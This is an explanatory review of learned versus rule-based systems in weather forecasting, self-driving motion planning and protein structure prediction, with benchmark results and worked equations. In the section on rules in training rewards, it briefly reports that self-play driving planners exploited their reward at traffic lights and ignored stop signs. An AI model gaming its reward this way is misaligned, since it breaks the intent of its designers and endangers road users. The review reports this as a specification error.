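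They trained five networks on each of five datasets and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
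| Strong cyclones in one ocean basin only | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The second row rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. When the networks in the third row started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken and gave no sign of error. Their scores on ordinary weather and on weaker cyclones were about the same as those of the networks trained on all the data.

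The network could transfer what it had learned between oceans, but not between kinds of storm. Its training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures far below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. They form by a different mechanism and have a different relationship between pressure and wind.

One might expect a missing physical law to explain the failure. Around a cyclone, air pressure and wind should nearly satisfy

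g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

where g is the acceleration of gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre and V is the wind speed. At 20° latitude, for example, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre requires the surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but the network trained on all storms broke it about as badly as the one trained without strong storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the absence of comparable storms, and that enforcing the rule might not help.

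The experiment compared only versions of one early model, so it doesn't show how a physical model would have done on the same storms. Nobody has repeated it with DeepMind's cyclone model, whose training data include many very strong cyclones. Some evidence suggests that newer models are more physically consistent. In the study by Chalumeau and colleagues, models reproduced the relationship between the strongest winds and lowest pressures after the researchers adjusted for the winds being too weak overall.

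### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared learned models with a physical one in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each land location and calendar month in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted later values beyond those limits as records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting every location and time separately.

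Over the whole of 2020, two learned models, GraphCast and Fuxi, forecast temperature better than the physics-based HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures alone, HRES beat both of them and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if forecasts for each location had a soft upper limit. For example, a forecast capped at the old heat record would be 1°C too low when the temperature passed that record by 1°C, and 5°C too low when it passed it by 5°C. HRES had much smaller biases of this kind.

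In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 41°C and an 80% chance of reaching 36°C. A network trained to minimize squared error should forecast the average, 37°C, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may reach 41°C. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also compared HRES and GraphCast on only the cases where both forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

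Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. They tested two learned models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the European Centre's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also corrected the physical ensemble using a simple formula with six fitted numbers for each location and lead time. The Brier score in the table is (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not, so lower is better.

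| Heat records in 2022 | Physical ensemble | Physical, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score at three days | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The average of each learned ensemble was off by 1.4 to 2.9°C on record heat, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the uncorrected physical ensemble. Correcting the physical ensemble with six fitted numbers removed most of its misses, so they came largely from bias and too narrow a range of forecasts, not from the equations failing in extreme heat.

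The result also depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. The table uses the starting conditions of HRES. These contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at three days. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were again better, by 7% and 10% at three days. About half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles, and more than 60% were hotter than any in the physical one.

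The reply removes the evidence that physical equations forecast record heat better than current learned models. Wessel and colleagues didn't test cold or wind, so the reply doesn't settle the question for either. They also don't rule out that learned models have trouble beyond their training data.

### The hybrid in a warmer climate

Researchers can test a model over years instead of days by raising the sea temperature in a simulation by the same amount everywhere and checking whether the atmosphere responds as physical models predict. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes an earlier study in which NeuralGCM reproduced several expected changes at 1°C and 2°C of warming, but departed from physical expectations at 4°C. In another experiment, Zhang and Merlis credited the dynamical core with keeping the response to 2°C of warming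 within bounds.

The propagation rule of Rocha and colleagues would predict this pattern, since a fitted part still helps to compute every step. The pattern doesn't prove that the network caused the failure, and *Hierarchical Testing* describes the reasons for NeuralGCM's successes and failures as largely unexplored.

Tests of the learned part alone support the same conclusion. In *Climate-invariant machine learning*, networks that had learned the effects of small-scale processes in a cold climate failed in the tropics of a warmer one. Rescaling their inputs and outputs using physical knowledge mostly fixed this. For example, air that is 4°C warmer can hold about 30% more water vapour, so the amount of vapour can go beyond the training range. Relative humidity, the percentage of the maximum the air can hold, stays on much the same scale in any climate. A small hand-specified step before the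 network can thus make an unfamiliar input familiar, much as the inverse-square term did in the gravity experiment of Xu and colleagues.

A core of hand-written equations may not be necessary for milder changes. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that NeuralGCM and two fully learned models, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM, reproduced most of the historical warming when given observed sea temperatures, without carbon dioxide levels as an input. But the sea temperatures already reflect much of that warming, because a warmer ocean warms the air above it and then the land.

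### What differs besides the equations

Each of these comparisons changes more than whether the equations of motion are written or learned. HRES has a resolution of about 9 kilometres, while ERA5, the main training data for the learned models, has a resolution of 31 kilometres. A learned model that makes a cyclone too weak may therefore be reproducing its training data accurately. Grid size makes the hybrid, NeuralGCM, even harder to judge. Wessel and colleagues could test it only on a 1.5° grid and on temperatures well above the ground. In that test, it beat the physical ensemble at most levels of heat but had no statistically significant advantage on record temperatures.

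The tests also differ in how unfamiliar their events were. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for every region. A temperature that breaks the record in London, however, may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network that uses the same weights for both places can learn about it from Madrid's data. Some of the records may also not have been new to the models, because Zhang and colleagues defined records by the weather up to 2017, while the version of GraphCast they tested on 2020 was trained on data through 2019. These differences may explain why removing storms worsened forecasts so much while the newer models coped well with record heat.

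Learned models haven't entirely replaced physical ones. Physical models helped produce the reanalyses that learned models train on, and most learned models still start each forecast from conditions that a physical system has estimated. The first learned models that work directly from observations are only now emerging.

Forecasters can combine physical and learned models. Alet and colleagues simulated adding DeepMind's model to the averages of physical models that the hurricane center uses. This reduced track errors by 28% on average, though the learned model alone was already much better than the existing average. For wind speed the gain was only 6%, and at long lead times the existing average beat the learned model alone. Alet and colleagues take this as evidence that physical models still add substantial value in forecasting a storm's strength.

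## Driving and protein structure: rules removed and rules restored

Forecasters know the equations that govern the air, but nobody has equations for when a driver should pull out around a parked van. The rules in a self-driving car are people's judgments about good driving, and engineers have replaced more and more of them with trained networks. Developers of programs that predict protein shapes have also removed many built-in rules. In both fields, developers have since restored some rules.

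### From separate stages to one trained system

A traditional self-driving system works in stages. Perception finds the lanes, cars and pedestrians in the sensor data, prediction forecasts where the cars and pedestrians will go, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Planning often remained hand-written after neural networks had taken over perception. An *end-to-end* system learns the whole process, from camera images to the vehicle's motion. UniAD, a well-known example from 2023, still has recognizable stages, but all of them, including the planner, are trained networks.

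Most end-to-end systems learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, points out that a recording contains only one of the acceptable actions and rarely includes a driver recovering from a mistake. A network that drifts slightly off course therefore soon meets situations that its training data lacked, and its errors grow.

### A simple rule beats the networks

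Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. One of them was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* a safety margin. Take a = 1 metre per second squared, δ = 4, a target of 15 metres per second and a margin of 20 metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second then speeds up at 0.55 metres per second squared if the gap is 40 metres. It slows gently, at 0.2, if the gap is 20 metres, and brakes at 3.2 if the gap is 10.

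Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 possible plans. It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps the same speed and direction, then picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

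The table gives scores out of 100. In the first two columns, the planner drives the simulated car, and a collision that is its fault usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. The last column measures only how closely the planner's plans match what the human driver did.

| Planner | Driving, traffic reacts | Driving, traffic replays a recording | Matching the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
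| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |

The planner that best predicted the human's path was among the worst at driving, because its small errors accumulated until it left the road. A hybrid of rules and learning won the 2023 nuPlan contest, but its learned component changed only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering and speed control never used that part, so the hybrid drove just like the rules alone.

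The test suited rule-based planners in several ways. Every planner received perfect perception and a detailed map, and PDM-Closed scored its plans with a formula much like the benchmark's. The simulated traffic also followed IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark paper, warns that this may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced this traffic with a learned model that behaves more like human drivers. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the learned Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly selected scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead, 90.6 to 88.5. The new traffic may in turn favour planners trained on human driving.

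### Crashed cars and jaywalkers

Ordinary driving is mostly following a lane, and PDM-Closed can do little else. It can't change lanes, for instance. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced interPlan, a set of 80 rarer scenarios. InterPlan adds construction zones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, and sets routes that require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic.

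PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42, and the best learned planners scored 25. Seven of the eight planners scored zero at accident sites. PDM-Closed stopped behind the crashed cars and waited because its rules gave it no way to go around them. It also handled jaywalkers worse than plain IDM did. In one scenario it swerved past the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped.

Even the score of 42 overstates how well the rules performed. More than half of PDM-Closed's total came from the lane-change scenarios, where it scored 62 at each of the three traffic levels but never reached the right lane. It could still score 62 because the score also rewards smooth and safe driving.

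Hallgarten and colleagues then had a language model choose among manoeuvres such as "merge left" and "overtake obstacle", which PDM-Closed carried out. With Llama-7B, a small early model, this raised the score to 53. The language model often switched between overtaking and waiting, so the car still got stuck.

### How learned planners caught up

Learned planners have improved mainly by practising in simulation, with less or no imitation of people. Xiaomi's planner, DriveRL, started from random weights and learned by trial and error in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. It averaged 93.0 on six nuPlan tests. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists scores that average 84.5 for PDM-Closed and 83.1 for replayed human driving on the same tests. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because a recording can't respond when simulated cars behave differently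 from the original ones.

Rare scenarios no longer clearly favour rules either. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the driving-software company Applied Intuition trained a planner without human demonstrations. It has no hand-written planner to fall back on, and they report that it is the first fully learned planner to lead both the standard nuPlan test and interPlan.

People still wrote rules for these systems, but put them in the training reward. In DriveRL, a serious violation such as a crash ends the run with a penalty. Otherwise, each moment earns a small reward proportional to

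q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆

where each q is a score from 0 to 1 for some aspect of safety, compliance or comfort. Because the scores multiply, a zero on one of them cancels the reward however good the others are.

A rule in the reward, like any training penalty, doesn't guarantee that the trained system will follow it, and a missing rule can be hard to notice. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners by having them drive among copies of themselves. The planners found ways to exploit the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave them no reason to stop at stop signs. Both are specification errors, as a missing line in a hand-written planner would be.

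### Old planners with a network's eyes

The nuPlan results depend on perfect perception, which no real car has. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, removed this advantage by replacing only the planner in UniAD. The new planners used the imperfect detections and forecasts from UniAD's networks and had no detailed map. Look tested 16 textbook designs in 436 photorealistic simulations. Each design combined one of four ways to choose a path with one of four ways to choose the motion along it.

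Nine of the 16 beat the learned planner. The best one searched for a path the car could physically drive, then optimized the car's steering and speed. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8.

| Car added to the scene | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

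Both planners used the same perception, so some of the collisions can be traced to planning. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be either perception or planning.

Slow driving explained part of the success of the racing programs that Verma and colleagues extracted from networks. Look checked whether it also explained the textbook planner's advantage. The textbook planner did start more slowly, but its advantage was largest, at 14.6 points, in the scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

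UniAD doesn't forecast that another driver will turn towards the test car, so the textbook planner avoids a place where the other car never goes. This explains the last row of the table, and the propagation rule of Rocha and colleagues would predict it.

UniAD is also an old baseline. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than every textbook planner. The simulator's scoring ignores driving direction too, so a planner loses no points for driving in the oncoming lane.

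### A checked fallback

An engineer can keep a learned driver and add a hand-written safety layer. The layer predicts whether the driver's next plan would break a stated limit, such as "no collision within two seconds". If so, it rejects the plan and switches to a fallback, usually braking. Like the filters that block illegal chess moves, the layer works regardless of how the network produced the plan. Dauner and colleagues cite DriveIRL, a learned planner with a hand-written safety filter, among the planners that have driven on real roads.

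*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a mostly learned planner. At every time step, each planner produces a plan, and a shared check rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds if all other road users kept their current speed and direction. A scoring formula selects between the plans that pass. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, close to the maximum possible on a dry road.

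The fallback has to start early enough to work. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the check rejects its plan when the obstacle is two seconds away, at a distance of 2v. Braking at a rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car stops in time if

v²/(2b) ≤ 2v, which means v ≤ 4b

With braking at 8 metres per second squared, this holds up to 32 metres per second (115 km/h), ignoring any delay before the brakes act. The two planners' original checks braked at 4.05 metres per second squared, which would be enough only up to 58 km/h, and they ran only when the car was below 18 km/h.

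Without the check, the combined system caused 40 collisions in 1,118 ordinary scenarios. With it, there were 16. Each planner caused 25 with its original check. Le Large and colleagues examined the remaining 16 collisions. Ten were unavoidable because of faults in the simulation, such as a car that started in the middle of a crash, and in two the other vehicle was really to blame. The other four came from noisy perception and the assumption that every road user keeps the same speed and direction.

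Combining the planners also helped in rare situations. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive\* and 41.2 for PDM-Closed. At accident sites, where each planner alone scored zero, Mosaic scored 29.8. But in four of the 14 kinds of ordinary scenario, it did slightly worse than the better of its two planners.

### What the fallback costs

Adding a second planner reduces emergency braking because when one planner's plan fails the check, the other's often passes. PDM-Closed failed in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive\* in 0.37%, but both failed at once in only 0.12%. That is still about 70 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The two planners tend to fail in the same difficult moments, and the check uses the same simple forecast for both.

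The 0.12% amounts to about 20 seconds of emergency braking in 4.6 hours of simulated driving, or about four seconds of full braking per hour. Passengers would not accept that rate in a car on the road, but the real rate would probably be lower because the test scenarios are more eventful than ordinary driving.

The figure doesn't separate necessary stops from needless ones. If a pedestrian 2 metres from the kerb walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the forecast has them in the road in 1.3 seconds, but most people stop at the kerb. When they do, full braking prevents nothing and may cause a rear-end collision. Forecasting further ahead would catch more real dangers but also cause more false alarms, because the forecast gets less accurate with time.

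False alarms can outnumber real ones because danger is rare. If the plan is dangerous at one time step in 10,000, and the check rejects 99% of dangerous plans and 0.1% of safe ones, about ten of every eleven rejections are needless.

The fallback can be wrong too. Mosaic's emergency stop is exempt from the check because braking is the last resort. That is sensible on most roads, but stopping on a railway crossing can be dangerous.

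### Proteins built from rigid pieces

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that Jumper, Evans and colleagues presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), learned to predict that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences. But its designers built in much of what chemists know about how amino acids fit together.

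AlphaFold 2 treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle of three atoms. The network predicts each triangle's position and orientation but can't change its shape. For the side chains, it predicts only the angles of rotation around certain bonds, and a fixed procedure then places the atoms at standard distances, so bond lengths within an amino acid are correct by construction. The design doesn't guarantee that neighbouring triangles join correctly, so training penalized bad joints and overlapping atoms, and an optional last step used a physical model to refine the structure.

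These rules suit chains of amino acids, but a drug molecule can have almost any arrangement of atoms. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the triangles and rotation angles. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure. The same method works for proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. According to the review *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction*, it is much more accurate than traditional docking software at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, and more accurate than a version of AlphaFold 2 made for groups of proteins at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets.

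### Impossible molecules

The new freedom lets AlphaFold 3 predict structures that can't exist. Many molecules have *chirality*, or handedness. They come in left- and right-handed forms with the same atoms and bonds, and a drug's mirror image may not fit the protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that the model got handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on PoseBusters, a benchmark for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, even though its input included a reference structure with the correct handedness. The model also sometimes puts atoms on top of one another, and whole chains have overlapped in complexes made from several copies of one protein.

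AlphaFold 3's developers partly restored the rules by generating several candidate structures and penalizing faulty ones in the ranking. The 4.4% rate of wrong handedness was measured with such a penalty in place. Ranking also made overlaps rarer, and nearly all that remained were in very large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA. Ranking doesn't correct the structures, so it can't help if every candidate has a fault.

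A rule can also act while the structure is forming. At each step, software can measure the overlap between atoms that aren't bonded, for example with

penalty = Σ max(0, minimum distance − actual distance)²

and push the atoms in the direction that lowers it. If the minimum is 3 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), two atoms 2 ångströms apart add 1 to the penalty, and two atoms 3.5 apart add nothing. This reaches faults that ranking can't, because it changes the candidate itself. It still guarantees less than a rigid triangle does, since the push competes with the network's own movements and may not win.

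### Valid structures and correct ones

A structure can obey every physical rule and still be wrong. Researchers usually count a predicted binding position as correct if it is within 2 ångströms of the measured one, by this average over the molecule's N atoms:

RMSD = √( Σ (distance of each atom from its true position)² / N )

A perfect molecule placed 5 ångströms out of position has an RMSD of 5 ångströms, although every bond is intact. But if a 30-atom molecule is in exactly the right place except that two atoms 2.3 ångströms apart have swapped positions, reversing its handedness, its RMSD is only √(2 × 2.3² / 30), or about 0.6 ångströms. It passes as correct even though it is a different molecule, so a test has to check validity and position separately.

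Physical rules help much less with position than with validity, and position is where models struggle with unfamiliar molecules. *A brief guideline for the studies of structure-function relationship of ion channels* reports that AlphaFold 3 can be fairly inaccurate for proteins without similar known structures. For ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, it usually gets the backbone right, but the drug-binding sites often need further work. Good results on familiar proteins may partly reflect recall of similar cases. One test is to alter the binding site so that the drug no longer fits and see whether the model still places it there.

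Rules can still be useful in situations their authors didn't foresee. In 2024, PDM-Closed handled rare traffic badly, but still better than planners trained on human driving. What a rule depends on matters more than whether its authors foresaw the situation. Software can check a molecule's handedness from the positions of its atoms alone, so the rule works equally well for a drug that nobody has made yet. The two-second collision check depends on a forecast of what other drivers will do, so it fails when one of them swerves.
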